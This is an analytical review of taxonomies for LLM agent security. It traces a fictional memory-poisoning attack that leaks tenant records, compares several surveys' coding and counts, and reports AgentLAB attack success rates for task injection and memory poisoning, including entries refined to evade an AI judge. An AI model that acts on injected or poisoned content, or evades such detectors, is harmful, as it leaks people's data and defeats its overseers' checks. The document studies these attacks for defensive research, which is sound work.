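| Autonomy level | Level 3 of 5 on the ability scale | Watch for unusual behaviour and make actions reversible | Whether the employee had to approve the email |

More detailed versions of these taxonomies fill some of the gaps in the last column. Ling and colleagues' arrows would show hostile content moving from a tool into memory, then into planning, and out through another tool. They wouldn't show that three weeks passed in the middle. The user roles that Feng and colleagues propose would record whether the employee approved the email, but not where the false claim came from.

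The suggested defences stop the attack at different points. The association could keep a list of approved recipients outside the agent's memory and block any email that sends tenants' records elsewhere. That would protect the tenants in step 3, but the false claim would stay in memory and still reach the second agent, which might later act on it in another way. Asking the employee to approve the email might fail, since the firm is a genuine contractor and the request would look normal. Making actions reversible would help little because the association can't take back an email. Only a defence at step 1 or 2, such as filtering the report or vetting the note, would prevent both the leak and the spread.

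An engineer who started with the component label would probably find those two places. But someone who had to choose a single component might well choose "action", because the email did the damage, and then repair the email tool.

### Trade-offs

How easily someone can apply a label depends partly on what they find out first. The association will probably learn of the attack when a tenant complains that a stranger knew her holiday dates. An employee could record a privacy failure that afternoon. They would have to search the agent's logs to identify the components, and they would need logs from three weeks earlier to find out when the false claim entered, if the association still had them.

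The privacy label is enough for the association to start warning tenants, but it gives little help with fixing the fault, because an employee who typed the wrong address would have caused the same kind of failure.

Attribute names also tend to last. Privacy has been on such lists for more than twenty years, although a name can take on a new meaning, as fairness did in TrustAgent. Component lists have to change as the systems do, and newer ones give the supply chain its own category. Frequent changes keep a taxonomy current but make it harder to compare incidents from different years.

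| Taxonomy | Effort to apply | Causes or harms | When agents change | Most useful to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle | Low for broad stages, high for a full path through a run | Causes, if someone can date them | Stages blur when agents learn during use | Developers, and anyone assigning responsibility |
| Attribute | Low once somebody notices the harm | Mostly harms | Names last, but definitions stretch | Auditors and regulators |
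| Component | Moderate, because it needs an accurate diagram | Location of the flaw | New parts need new categories | Security engineers and developers |
| Autonomy level | Low for a whole agent, higher for each of its functions | Neither; it indicates how much a person can catch | Levels last, but example systems date quickly | Regulators and managers |

The last column is a matter of emphasis, since most of these people need more than one taxonomy. For example, an auditor who finds a privacy failure will also want to know which control failed. Chu offers system designers, security researchers, regulators and practitioners separate reading routes through a single survey. Designers focus on the agent's layers and the defences, while regulators skim the attacks on tools and concentrate on governance.

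Autonomy is particularly difficult for regulators. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but Chu notes that it gives no way to specify which steps of a 30-step plan a person must check. Giving the whole agent a single autonomy level wouldn't settle this either, because the regulator would need to know which actions require approval. In the housing association's case, that includes whether anyone had to approve emails containing tenants' records.

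### A label with four parts

Combining axes should make it possible to record the harm without losing the location of the flaw. In September 2026, *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* proposed a combined taxonomy that describes a threat as T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩:

- S is the affected surface: goal and state, reasoning and planning, memory and knowledge, action and tools, policy and logic, infrastructure, supply chain, or governance and oversight.
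- B is the boundary that information or authority crosses. It may lie between the agent and a human, another agent, a tool or service, or the environment. There are also boundaries with infrastructure, the supply chain and governance.
- P is the violated security property.
- A is the architecture in which researchers have tested the threat: a single agent, a hierarchy under a supervisor, a pipeline, a group of equals, or a graph-like network that may change as it runs.

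The taxonomy's surfaces axis extends classification by component, and its properties axis extends classification by trustworthiness attribute. Its boundaries axis addresses the objection that component labels neglect what passes between parts. The taxonomy has no axis for lifecycle stage or autonomy level, so it combines only two of the four common approaches and adds two other axes.

The eight properties include the familiar confidentiality and availability, along with physical safety for robots and similar systems. Oversight and accountability means that people can see consequential actions, trace them to a source, and intervene. Instead of one general heading for integrity, there are four specific ones:

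- Goal integrity: the agent pursues its authorised objective, within the constraints that come with it. An agent can reason quite consistently towards a goal that an attacker has substituted.
- State and knowledge integrity: nobody makes unauthorised changes to the agent's observations, memory, retrieved material or shared records.
- Action and authorisation integrity: the agent's actions stay within the authority it has received, even when it combines several tools or delegates a task.
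- Interaction and trust integrity: the agent treats information and instructions according to their source and that source's authority.

These distinctions are useful because an "integrity" violation could otherwise mean a false note, a substituted goal or an email the agent had no authority to send. They also cover cases in which every component works. An agent that publishes salaries it was allowed to read only for payroll violates both action integrity and authorisation integrity.

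The boundaries between the properties are less clear. The housing association's agent did book the inspection, so one analyst might decide that its goal was intact. Another might argue that keeping tenants' records private was a constraint on the goal, so sending them violated goal integrity. The definition supports the second reading, but by that standard almost any unauthorised action also violates goal integrity.

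Applied to the whole attack, the combined label would look roughly like this:

- Surfaces: reasoning and planning, memory and knowledge, action and tools.
- Boundaries: agent–tool, agent–agent.
- Properties: interaction and trust integrity, state and knowledge integrity, action and authorisation integrity, confidentiality.
- Architecture: none.

The hostile report counts as crossing the agent–tool boundary if a file-reading tool delivered it, because *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* uses this boundary for any content that a tool returns. But the paper also places instructions hidden in web pages and files under the agent–environment boundary, so two careful people could easily choose different labels.

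The architecture entry is empty because the attack is fictional and nobody has tested it. This axis describes the available research more than the threat. The association's two agents form a small pipeline, and the taxonomy's entry for threats that spread between agents lists several architectures but no pipeline. That omission shouldn't reassure a manager, because it means only that the reviewed research did not report a test on that architecture.

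### The cost of combining

Choosing one label from each axis gives 8 × 7 × 8 × 5 = 2,240 possible combinations. The taxonomy also has a sixth architecture label, M, for multi-agent systems whose structure is unclear, which brings the total to 2,688.

The real total is much higher because each axis allows several labels at once. If every axis must have at least one label, an axis with n labels has 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations. Without M, this gives 255 × 127 × 255 × 31, or about 256 million possible descriptions.

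A person classifying a threat answers four questions instead of searching through every combination. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* groups the known threats into 32 families, much as Avižienis and colleagues kept only the likely combinations of fault types.

Consistency is a bigger problem, because each added axis gives people another chance to disagree. If two people choose one label on each of four axes and agree on each choice 90% of the time, independently, they will agree on the complete label only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. Real agreement rates may be higher or lower, and disagreement on one axis may well affect another.

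Combined labels also leave little data for each combination. A thousand incidents divided among 2,240 combinations would average fewer than one each, so researchers could not compare the combinations reliably. They could still ignore three of the axes and count incidents by property or by boundary alone. If a database recorded only "privacy", researchers could not later use it to determine which boundary an attack had crossed. Recording every axis may therefore be worth the extra work even when most reports use only one at a time.

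### Restoring the order of events

The full four-part label in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* does not record the order of the steps or how one led to another, and neither do the boundary labels alone.

In a different attack on the housing association, the attacker takes control of the scheduling agent, which tells the inspection agent that the surveying firm may receive tenants' records. The inspection agent saves the claim and emails the list. The surfaces, boundaries and properties are the same as before, but filtering inspection reports would not stop this attack. The association would need to check messages from the scheduling agent.

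The original attack has three surfaces, two boundaries and four properties, which could combine in 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 ways. The label doesn't show which of these combinations occurred. For example, a reader could not tell whether the tenants lost their privacy through the email tool or the second agent.

Labelling each step separately restores much of this information:

| Step | Surface | Boundary | Property |
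|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the report | Reasoning and planning | Agent–tool | Interaction and trust integrity |
| 2. Save the claim | Memory and knowledge | None | State and knowledge integrity |
| 3. Email the list | Action and tools | Agent–tool | Action and authorisation integrity; confidentiality |
| 4. Pass on the claim | Memory and knowledge | Agent–agent | State and knowledge integrity |

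The alternative attack would begin with an agent–agent crossing, so the two sequences already differ in the first row. Step 2 crosses no boundary because none of the seven separates an agent's reasoning from its own memory.

Even this sequence can mislead, because it shows the order of the steps but not what caused them. The email in step 3 and the message in step 4 both followed from the claim in memory, though a reader might assume that the email led to the message. Blocking the email would leave the second agent exposed, while deleting the claim soon after step 2 would prevent both. To record this, the classifier needs arrows from step 1 to step 2, and from step 2 to steps 3 and 4. Four steps contain six pairs that might need an arrow, and 20 steps contain 190.

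Labelling also takes longer. The table requires at least 12 choices, and two people who agree on each choice 90% of the time would produce identical tables only about 28% of the time. They would also have to agree on where one step ends and the next begins. Even with exactly one surface, one boundary and one property per step, there are 448 possible labels for each step and 448⁴, or about 40 billion, four-step sequences. Researchers would therefore have to look for recurring parts of sequences, such as a tool result that enters memory and later triggers an action.

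Working out the sequence also requires records that many systems may not keep. Chu cites a study of agent logs in which every framework lost at least 30% of the causal evidence under normal conditions. If the association's log doesn't connect the stored claim to the inspection report, an investigator has to guess where the claim came from, and a wrong guess could lead the association to filter the wrong source.

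A simpler record would include only the entry point, the first lasting change and the harm. For the original attack, these are the report, the stored claim and the email. This record would distinguish it from the attack through the scheduling agent but omit the later spread. The harder part is identifying the origin, path and later influence of a poisoned message or memory entry, which *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* leaves as an open research question.

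### Six dimensions for software engineers

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, combine axes for a different purpose. Their March 2026 review treats agent security largely as a problem of software engineering and asks what people should have done before, during and after an attack. It concerns "open" agentic systems, to which outside developers can add tools. The taxonomy has six dimensions:

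- Failure mode: nine kinds of failure, including indirect prompt injection, memory poisoning, abuse of delegation between agents, and weak governance.
- Lifecycle phase: specification, design, implementation, testing, deployment or operations.
- Trust boundary: seven interfaces, including those between outside content and the agent, between planning and execution, and between memory and future sessions.
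- Capability surface: nine resources that the agent can affect, such as files, passwords, cloud services and physical equipment.
- Control locus: seven places for a defence, from the prompt and the tool to audits and organisational rules.
- Evidence type: six kinds of support, such as prototypes, benchmarks and experience from deployed systems.

Choosing one label from each of the six dimensions gives 9 × 6 × 7 × 9 × 7 × 6 = 142,884 combinations. But the last two dimensions describe defences and research, so describing an attack would normally need only the first four, which have 3,402 combinations.

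Classifying agents by capability surface distinguishes agents that may share an autonomy level, such as one that books rooms and one that moves money. The boundary between memory and future sessions also fits the housing association's attack better than any of the seven boundaries in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, because that is where a stored claim becomes dangerous.

Chen and colleagues use the lifecycle of a software product, which makes it easier to assign work. Specification covers what the agent may do, deployment covers how an organisation approves and installs its tools, and operations covers later work such as logging, revoking permissions and recovering from an attack. They separate deployment from operations because an organisation may install a tool once and then run it for months under changing permissions. Their lifecycle has a place for the person who installs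 a malicious tool, unlike those in the surveys by Wang and colleagues and by Ling and colleagues. However, it excludes poisoned training data, so it can't replace a model lifecycle for tracing a backdoor.

They test the taxonomy on an invented incident. A programmer asks a coding agent to summarise problem reports, one of which contains hidden instructions. The agent reads the programmer's cloud passwords and sends them to an attacker, and the logs show only ordinary tool calls. According to Chen and colleagues, a conventional taxonomy would call this indirect prompt injection and lead to better filters or more training for the model. Theirs identifies three failures:

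- In specification, nobody limited the agent to the project's files.
- In deployment, nobody checked the origin of the tool server.
- In operations, the logs did not connect the password read to the outgoing request.

The first failure is a persuasive example because limiting the agent to the project's files would have protected the passwords even if the model had followed the hidden instructions. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to other taxonomies, since a component taxonomy could also lead an engineer to restrict file access.

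Including the second failure is harder to justify, because the hidden instructions came from a problem report and nothing in the incident suggests that the tool server was malicious. Checking the server's origin would have been good practice but probably wouldn't have stopped the theft. Like the combined label, the taxonomy lists faults in the system without showing which of them caused the loss.

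For the housing association, the same approach would probably identify a missing rule about who may receive tenants' records, a memory design that accepts claims from outsiders, and logs that don't connect the email to the inspection report. These findings would go to the people who wrote the agent's requirements, designed its memory and run it, respectively. The approach is less helpful with step 4 because, although abuse of delegation is one of the failure modes, none of the seven trust boundaries lies between two agents.

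Chen and colleagues propose a way to record causes outside the labels. Every memory entry would include the user request, the step in the agent's plan and the permission that produced it. If someone later found the entry to be false, the system could cancel whatever depended on it. In the housing association's case, that might include the second agent's copy of the claim, if the record travelled with the message. Their full design has five layers of controls, and they know of no deployed system that implements all of them.

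The six-part taxonomy may also need clearer definitions. When Chen and colleagues count papers by lifecycle phase, their list includes "Exec", "Input" and "Memory", none of which is among the six phases they define. Only one analyst coded the papers, so Chen and colleagues could not measure agreement between coders. They recommend that future studies have a second person code a random 20% of the papers.

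### Adding the length of the delay

Chu uses only two axes but makes one of them time. The April 2026 survey divides an agent system into seven layers: the foundation model, reasoning and planning, memory, tool execution, coordination between agents, the ecosystem of outside packages and tool servers, and governance. It also sorts attacks by the time between planting something hostile and the resulting harm:

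- T1: the harm occurs during the same call to the model.
- T2: it occurs later in the same session.
- T3: it occurs in a later session, after the agent has written hostile content to lasting memory.
- T4: the delay does not depend on sessions. The agent's behaviour may drift with no single hostile input, or a backdoor in the model may wait for a trigger.

This produces 7 × 4 = 28 cells, which are far easier to use than thousands of combinations. The planted claim belongs to memory and T3. A prompt injection that makes the agent immediately send an email belongs to tool execution and T1. The model's lifecycle would put both attacks under "deployment", but the time axis separates them.

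The separation also affects how investigators look for an attack. In a T3 case, they can compare memory entries across sessions and may find the false claim. That search would miss a T4 backdoor, because the attacker has changed the model's parameters instead of its memory. T4 is a less natural group, since it combines backdoors with drift, which may involve no attacker at all. Chu recommends long-term monitoring for drift, but monitoring can't reveal a backdoor that hasn't yet activated. Chu gives the two problems separate subclasses for this reason.

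Some cells have a recommended set of defences. For memory poisoning across sessions, Chu suggests limiting who can write to memory, recording the source of each entry, requiring several sources to agree before the agent stores something, and prioritising trusted entries during retrieval. Requiring agreement would probably have stopped the surveying firm's claim, which appeared in only one report. It might also stop the agent from remembering that a particular roof leaks, since inspection reports contain many true facts that nobody else has recorded. Chu warns that the defences could still fail if several sources supported the same false entry.

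The second agent needs a different set of defenses, including signed messages and different models for different agents. Signing wouldn't help here, because the signature would correctly show that the message in step 4 came from the inspection agent. Chu acknowledges that signing doesn't protect against a compromised sender.

The grid shows the order of an attack's steps no better than the other combined taxonomies do, so Chu adds diagrams of three recurring attack paths. In one, a compromised outside component brings a backdoor into the model, and the backdoor later corrupts the agent's planning. The housing association's attack would start at tool execution, enter memory, return to tool execution and end at coordination. A reader couldn't work out that path from the grid's 28 cells alone.

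The two axes also don't record who was harmed or how. Chu names the main security goals at stake in each layer, but integrity comes first in all seven, so the goals add little to the layer label. A leaked list of tenants and a fraudulent refund can both result from memory attacks of class T3, so an auditor would still need a separate label for privacy.

Chu supports the division into layers with a formal argument that a defence for one layer cannot protect another. Let d be a defence that reads data only from layer i, and let a be an attack that puts hostile content only in a different layer, j. If the two layers share no data, then

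Pr[defenders detect or block a, with d in place] = Pr[they do so without d]

In the proof, the attack changes nothing that d reads, so d receives the same input whether or not the attack happens. This is correct, but it follows almost directly from the assumptions. In the housing association's attack, roughly the same sentence appears in a report, in memory and in a message to the second agent. A text filter could inspect it in all three places, and catching it in the report would prevent the later steps. Chu argues that most deployed defences read from only one layer and accepts that defences spanning several layers need separate analysis. The result is a good reason not to rely on a document filter once the sentence is in memory, but it doesn't show that such a filter is useless against memory poisoning.

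## Counts from coded reviews of the research

A grid like Chu's can sort research papers as well as attacks. Reviewers run a fixed search, discard papers outside their topic, and label the rest using a set of categories. They count the papers under each label and treat a low count as a possible gap in the research. The counts might reveal a kind of risk that a taxonomy has led researchers to overlook, but only if the reviewers' own categories include it.

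### How reviewers choose the papers

Chu began with 1,634 records. Removing duplicates left 1,121, checking titles and abstracts left 313, and reading full texts left 116. Chu then placed each paper in one or more of the grid's 28 cells, making 144 placements.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* covers 66 studies from 2022 to 2026. A study qualified if it attacked an agent, analysed a weakness in a part such as memory, examined risks from an agent's interactions with people, tools or other agents, or offered a taxonomy of agent threats. The reviewers analysed 22 of these studies more closely, choosing those that had tested a concrete attack, described it in enough detail, and released some of their materials, such as code or prompts. A team that broke into a company's private system might be unable to release any materials, so the last requirement could easily exclude realistic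 attacks.

The reviewers also left out general work on jailbreaks and poisoned training data unless the attack involved something particular to agents. Ling and colleagues drew similar boundaries, as did Chen and colleagues. These rules are sensible for a review of agents, but they exclude much of the research on the training stage, so a low count for that stage can't show that researchers neglect it. The counts are also a poor test of lifecycle taxonomies, which are most useful for the training stage.

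### One agent or several

Of the 22 attack studies in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, 16 use single agents and 6 use several. Ten of the 11 benchmarks it examines also test single agents. The benchmark count adds little to the study count because ten of the benchmarks come from studies already among the 22. According to the paper, its findings describe the selected studies and don't establish gaps in the whole field.

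Larger collections show a similar imbalance. Ling and colleagues classified 200 of their 247 papers as mainly about single agents and 47 as mainly about multi-agent systems. The updated version of *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) covers 274 papers, 86 of them about threats to agents, and records the channels through which each attack reaches the agent. Of the 74 papers that name a channel, 24 cover attacks through tool results and only 5 cover attacks through messages between agents. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, likewise rate research on multi-agent interaction as exploratory and defences for prompts as well established.

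These reviews are not independent. For example, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and AgentPoison appear in both *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* and the survey by Shahriar and colleagues. Even so, the shortage of multi-agent research is probably the best supported of the gaps, since it appears under several ways of counting. The shortage may also be shrinking. In Ling and colleagues' collection, the multi-agent share rose from under 10% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, then fell to 17% in the first four months of 2026.

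It's harder to say how large the share ought to be. If most agents in use work alone, a fifth of the research might be reasonable for multi-agent systems. The imbalance also doesn't show that taxonomies led researchers to ignore groups of agents, as Zhang and colleagues' criticism might suggest. Researchers may have focused on single agents because they are easier to set up and attack.

Small collections can also give the wrong impression of how much research covers defences. Only 7 of the 22 attack studies test a defence, but the reviewers selected these studies because they contained attacks. In the wider collection by Ling and colleagues, 66 papers are mainly about attacks and 64 are mainly about defences. About a third of the studies in each group test a defence (5 of the 16 single-agent studies and 2 of the 6 multi-agent studies), so the 22 studies don't suggest that multi-agent research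 is especially short of defence tests.

### Is planning the most studied stage or one of the least?

Shahriar and colleagues divide an agent's loop into eight stages and record where each attack makes the agent fail. They found enough detail to do this in 78 papers. Reasoning and action selection (the choice of a particular action or tool) dominate, and they conclude that the stages that carry information from one step to the next, including planning, "remain largely untested". The counts by Ling and colleagues seem to show the opposite:

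| Stage | Shahriar and colleagues, of 78 attack papers | Ling and colleagues, of 247 papers of all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Input or perception | 6 | 225 |
| Reasoning | 54 | No separate category |
| Planning | 7 | 227 |
| Action selection or decision | 41 | 166 |
| Execution | 9 | 209 |
| Observation of results | 5 | Part of input |
| Retrieval or memory | 5 | 82 |
| Reflection | 0 | No separate category |
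| Output | No separate category | 151 |

Ling and colleagues applied the planning label to 92% of the papers in their collection, while Shahriar and colleagues applied it to 9% of theirs. Both groups define planning in much the same way, as breaking a goal into steps. The difference probably comes mostly from how they assigned labels: Shahriar and colleagues looked for the stage where the failure appears, while Ling and colleagues labelled every stage where a risk, a defence or an evaluation acts. With the remaining labels included, for monitoring and for communication and coordination between agents, Ling and colleagues' papers average nearly five stages each. Their planning label applies to so many papers that it is little help in identifying what researchers have concentrated on.

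Whether a review has a separate category for reasoning also affects its counts. Suppose an agent reads a hostile document, concludes that a supplier is trustworthy and plans a payment to it. Shahriar and colleagues could count this under reasoning, but a reviewer without that category would most likely count it under planning. The low count for planning is therefore partly a result of counting most of the papers under the neighbouring category of reasoning.

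The count of zero is just as fragile for reflection, the stage in which an agent evaluates its own work before answering. Shahriar and colleagues describe an attack that rewrites retrieved text in a different tone, so that the agent either checks its work endlessly or stops too soon. They call it an attack on self-correction but treat it as a failure of reasoning in their count. Another coder could reasonably have put it under reflection, and the count for that stage would then not be zero.

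They also sorted attacks by origin. About half (50.5%) exist only because of the agent's tools, memory or other parts outside the underlying language model. Another 41.4% come from the model itself, either unchanged or made more effective by those parts, and the remaining 8.1% were hard to classify. The percentages match counts of 50, 41 and 8 out of 99, though other totals are possible. Because 99 is more than the 86 threat papers, the percentages are probably shares of labels rather than papers.

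The split differs by type of attack. Of the 25 labels for jailbreaks, 20 are for attacks that the agent inherits from its model or amplifies. Of the 36 labels for injections, 23 are for attacks specific to agents, since many injections arrive through tool results that a chatbot never reads. A chatbot taxonomy applied unchanged to agents would therefore fit many of the injections poorly, and a taxonomy that covered only the parts an agent adds to its model would miss most of the jailbreaks.

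### Delayed attacks and everyday operations

The main gap Chu reports is in slow attacks on the upper layers of an agent system (coordination between agents, outside packages and tool servers, and governance). Slow attacks take effect in a later session or have a delay that doesn't depend on sessions. The six cells for such attacks on these layers hold 9 of the 144 placements (6.3%), compared with about 31 if placements were spread evenly.

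Chu's collection of 116 papers includes 26 on attacks against coordination and the outside ecosystem and 16 on governance and alignment, so more than a third of the papers concern the upper layers. Most of these must concern quick effects, given how few placements the slow cells have. Chu's claim that the upper layers are "severely under-studied" is therefore too broad, because only research on slow attacks there is scarce.

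Some of Chu's rules made this gap look smaller and others made it look larger. Preprints up to 2024 needed at least 20 citations, but Chu admitted 26 newer papers with fewer because they addressed thinly covered areas, which should have helped fill the gap. However, when a paper's layer or delay was unclear, Chu chose the lower layer and the shorter delay, which moved doubtful papers out of the six cells that turned out to have few papers. Chu also classified an attack as crossing sessions only if it involved an explicit write to lasting memory, which favours the memory layer.

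Chu doesn't claim that the count in any single cell is accurate to better than one paper. If all six cells were undercounted by one paper each, their corrected total would be 15 of 150 placements, or 10%. That is still less than half of the 21% that an even spread would give, so small coding errors probably don't explain the gap. But there's no particular reason to expect an even spread, since some combinations of layer and delay may describe attacks that are rare or barely possible.

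Few benchmarks test slow attacks, but the stronger claim that none in the survey do is doubtful. Chu describes BackdoorLLM as a benchmark covering eight backdoor strategies and counts it among the slow attacks. AgentLAB, which *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* includes, tests delayed memory poisoning. Shahriar and colleagues found that one of their 25 benchmark papers tests lasting memory.

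Research on memory attacks is also catching up. When Chu extended the search by a year, the number of papers on memory attacks that cross sessions rose from 3 to 6, while the group of six cells with few papers grew only from 8 papers to 9 in total.

Chen and colleagues find a related gap in research on how organisations run agents. Of the 50 papers they reviewed, 11 cover attacks, 12 defences and 10 benchmarks, but only 3 are audits and 2 cover operations. They judge the research weak on deployment controls, everyday governance, the integrity of lasting memory, and ways to withdraw permissions from an agent. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* also reports less coverage of human oversight, governance and attacks that cross sessions. More than one review therefore finds limited coverage of lasting compromise and oversight, though the reviews measure it somewhat differently.

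Chen and colleagues looked for the shortage of operations research because they divide the software lifecycle into phases that include deployment and operations. The counts by agent-loop stage would not have exposed this shortage. Research papers may also be the wrong place to look for this work, because a company with a good procedure for cancelling an agent's passwords might describe it only in an internal manual.

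### Few counts by property, and fewer by autonomy

The closest thing to a count by trust property is a count of attackers' aims. Among 79 papers that state an aim, Shahriar and colleagues found 52 in which attackers try to make an agent act without authority, 37 in which they try to steal data, and 14 in which they try to stop a service from working. Some papers state more than one aim. These aims roughly match the older categories of attacks on integrity, confidentiality and availability, so availability gets the least attention of the three.

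Fairness is not among the aims they list or the eight properties in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*. Without a category for it, nobody can tell from these reviews whether researchers have neglected unfair treatment by agents. The tables would look the same whether ten papers or none discussed a discriminatory hiring agent.

These reviews do not break down their threat counts by the autonomy of the attacked agents. Shahriar and colleagues use a four-level autonomy scale, running from agents that only make recommendations to agents that complete whole tasks with little or no human involvement. But they apply it to agents that do security work, such as searching for weaknesses or sorting alerts. Of 47 offensive agents, 39 are at the top level, compared with 5 of 35 defensive ones.

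They also report that 30 of the 35 defensive agents keep some form of human approval, while only 8 of the 47 offensive agents do. They assumed that every agent below the top autonomy level has an approval step, so these figures follow directly from the levels and add no new evidence. The counts show that developers give offensive agents more freedom, at least in research, but not whether freer agents are easier to attack or do more damage after an attack. To find that out, reviewers would need to record whether a person had to approve the attacked agent's actions in each experiment, and then compare the results.

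### Who assigned the labels

Chu coded all 116 papers alone and did not formally test whether another coder would choose the same labels. Ling and colleagues did not record each coder's choices separately, so they report no agreement statistics. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* describes repeated coding of its papers but reports neither a second coder nor an agreement figure. None of these three reviews provides a measure of how well another team could reproduce its counts.

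Coders can agree closely when the categories are concrete, as the two raters did when they matched on 29 of 30 errors by AI judges. Deciding whether a paper is about "planning" or "decision" is harder. Ling and colleagues tried to make classification easier with written boundary rules. For example, a page that an agent browses counts as web content, a response from a tool it has called as tool output, and a script in its working folder as a file. Coders could still find it hard to classify a case where an agent uses a browsing tool to open a page containing a script.

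Disagreement between coders affects small categories most, and reviewers rely on those categories to identify gaps in the research. Suppose a second coder moved one in ten of the 54 reasoning papers in the count by Shahriar and colleagues to planning. Reasoning would fall to 49 and still be the largest category, but planning would grow from 7 to 12 and look much less neglected.

Chu gives 44 papers for January 2025 to April 2026 when explaining the selection rules, but the yearly totals for that period are 31 and 22, or 53 in total. The difference of nine might have an innocent explanation, such as different versions of the collection, but it is as large as the entire group of placements behind Chu's main gap. Chu does release the labels for each paper, so others could check them or recode a sample.

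### Popularity and danger

Ling and colleagues distinguish between a research topic's popularity, the strength of the evidence about it, and its importance in deployed systems, which readers of such counts can easily confuse. Their counts directly measure only popularity. Of their 247 papers, 169 are preprints, including 47 of the 66 attack papers and 48 of the 64 defence papers. Chen and colleagues, whose 50 papers include 37 preprints, treat claims that rest only on preprints as provisional. A preprint may be sound, but twenty preprints on one topic don't necessarily provide stronger evidence than two careful, repeated experiments.

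How often researchers study an attack also depends on how convenient it is to study. Of the 74 papers that specify an attack channel in the count by Shahriar and colleagues, 42 use the user's message or the standing instructions. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that researchers favour this route because it needs no tools, lasting memory or second agent. Of the 77 papers that state how much access the attacker has, 61 require only the ability to query the model, or no access at all. Such attacks are also the easiest to test, so the figure is weak evidence of how real attackers divide their efforts. It does show that researchers have found many ways to attack agents without special access.

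Results can be hard to compare even within a well-studied category. Shahriar and colleagues found 124 benchmarks and data sets in the threat papers they reviewed, and 93 of them appear in only one paper. Two defences in the same category may therefore never have been tested on the same tasks.

A category with few papers is at least as ambiguous. Chu says the six cells with few papers contain the most severe threats, which may be true, but the number of papers can't establish it. A risk may have few papers because it is hard to test, or because people described it somewhere the reviewers did not search. Chu acknowledges that the search systematically excluded talks at hacker conferences, companies' security advisories and reports by teams that test systems through simulated attacks. Two reports of real incidents entered the survey only because Chu traced them through citations.

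## Controlled attack experiments

Experiments can show whether an attack works, which counting papers can't. A researcher can attack an agent, change one thing about it, such as the layout of its network, and attack it again. If the result changes and a taxonomy has no label for what the researcher changed, the taxonomy is missing a factor that matters in practice. The results need careful reading, though, because studies define a successful attack differently.

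### Three meanings of success

Suppose an attacker wants an agent to email a customer's file to a stranger. Researchers could count a success at any of three points:

- Changed response: the agent's text does what the attacker wanted, for example by announcing that it will send the file. *PISmith* (2026) has a language model judge whether a response fulfils the attacker's task. Two people checked 200 of these cases and agreed with the judge on 196.
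- Redirected agent: the agent tries to take the attacker's action. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), an attack succeeds if the attacker's target text appears in the values that the agent passes to a tool, such as one that sends email.
- Verified effect: something outside the agent has changed. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reads success from a simulated ledger of resources and ignores what the agent reports.

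An attack can succeed at one stage and fail at the next. *Conartist* (2026) examined 401 cases in which an earlier attack, StepJack, had reached an agent that operates a computer. In 298 of them (74%), the agent never carried out the harmful operation, although StepJack's early steps could still draw agents away from their tasks. A study that counted every diverted agent as a success for the attack would therefore report a higher success rate. Emphasizing StepJack's failures helps *Conartist*'s case for its own rival attack, but the distinction between diverting an agent and getting it to carry out the harmful operation is sound.

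Some definitions fall between these points. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025), a study of coding editors, counts malicious commands that the editor ran. Running a command goes further than attempting it, but the command may not achieve its purpose. Two raters checked 339 of the study's 2,826 results by hand and agreed on 98% of them.

A single paper can also use one name for different measurements. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) reports attack success rates for several attacks on groups of agents. For one attack, the rate is the share of questions the group refuses to answer. For others, it is the share the group gets wrong, which would include any mistakes the attack didn't cause.

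A rate of 90% in one study and 40% in another therefore doesn't show that the first attack is more dangerous. The studies probably also differ in their models, tasks, number of attempts and assumptions about what the attacker can reach. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* reports that inconsistent metrics limit comparison. Comparisons within one study are safer if the definition stays the same.

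An attack's verified effects are usually the best evidence of danger, partly because they require less judgement. In *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make payments, a panel of AI judges agreed poorly at one difficulty level (kappa = 0.167). The main results didn't depend on the panel, because anyone could check whether money had moved.

### Poisoned memory and the delay before harm

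*AgentLAB* runs its 644 cases in 28 simulated environments, against agents based on six models. An evaluator compares each agent's actions with the tool calls that the attacker's task requires, so a successful attack is generally one that redirected the agent to that task.

In the memory-poisoning cases, the attacker plants false preferences in one phase and exploits them in a later one. The attacker revises the hidden text until an AI judge finds it inconspicuous. In task injection, a second kind of attack, the attacker splits a harmful task across several pieces of content that the agent reads during its current job, so nothing has to persist in memory.

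*AgentLAB* also tries a detector that scans the results of tool calls for malicious instructions. These are the attack success rates with and without it:

| Model | Task injection | With detector | Memory poisoning | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 93.1% | 6.9% | 48.0% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 86.8% | 35.4% | 34.6% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 12.7% | 63.3% | 31.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.1% | 13.8% | 67.3% | 55.1% |
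| GPT-5.1 | 21.5% | 2.8% | 51.3% | 38.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.8% | 32.7% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted every task injection, but more than a third of the memory attacks against it succeeded. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1 were also more vulnerable to memory attacks than to task injection, while the other three models were more vulnerable to task injection. An agent's resistance to hostile text when it first arrives is evidently a poor predictor of its resistance to similar text stored in its memory.

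The detector's results support the objection that component labels leave out what passes between components. On Qwen-3, the detector cut task injection by 86 percentage points but memory poisoning by only 7, although both attacks entered through material the agent read. An engineer who tested only the tool interface would have judged the detector highly effective. The gap may exist because a false preference looks less like an instruction than an injected task does.

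Besides the delay, the two attacks differ in their goals, and the attacker refined the memory entries to escape notice. A cleaner experiment would give the agent the same text twice, once for immediate use and once through its memory.

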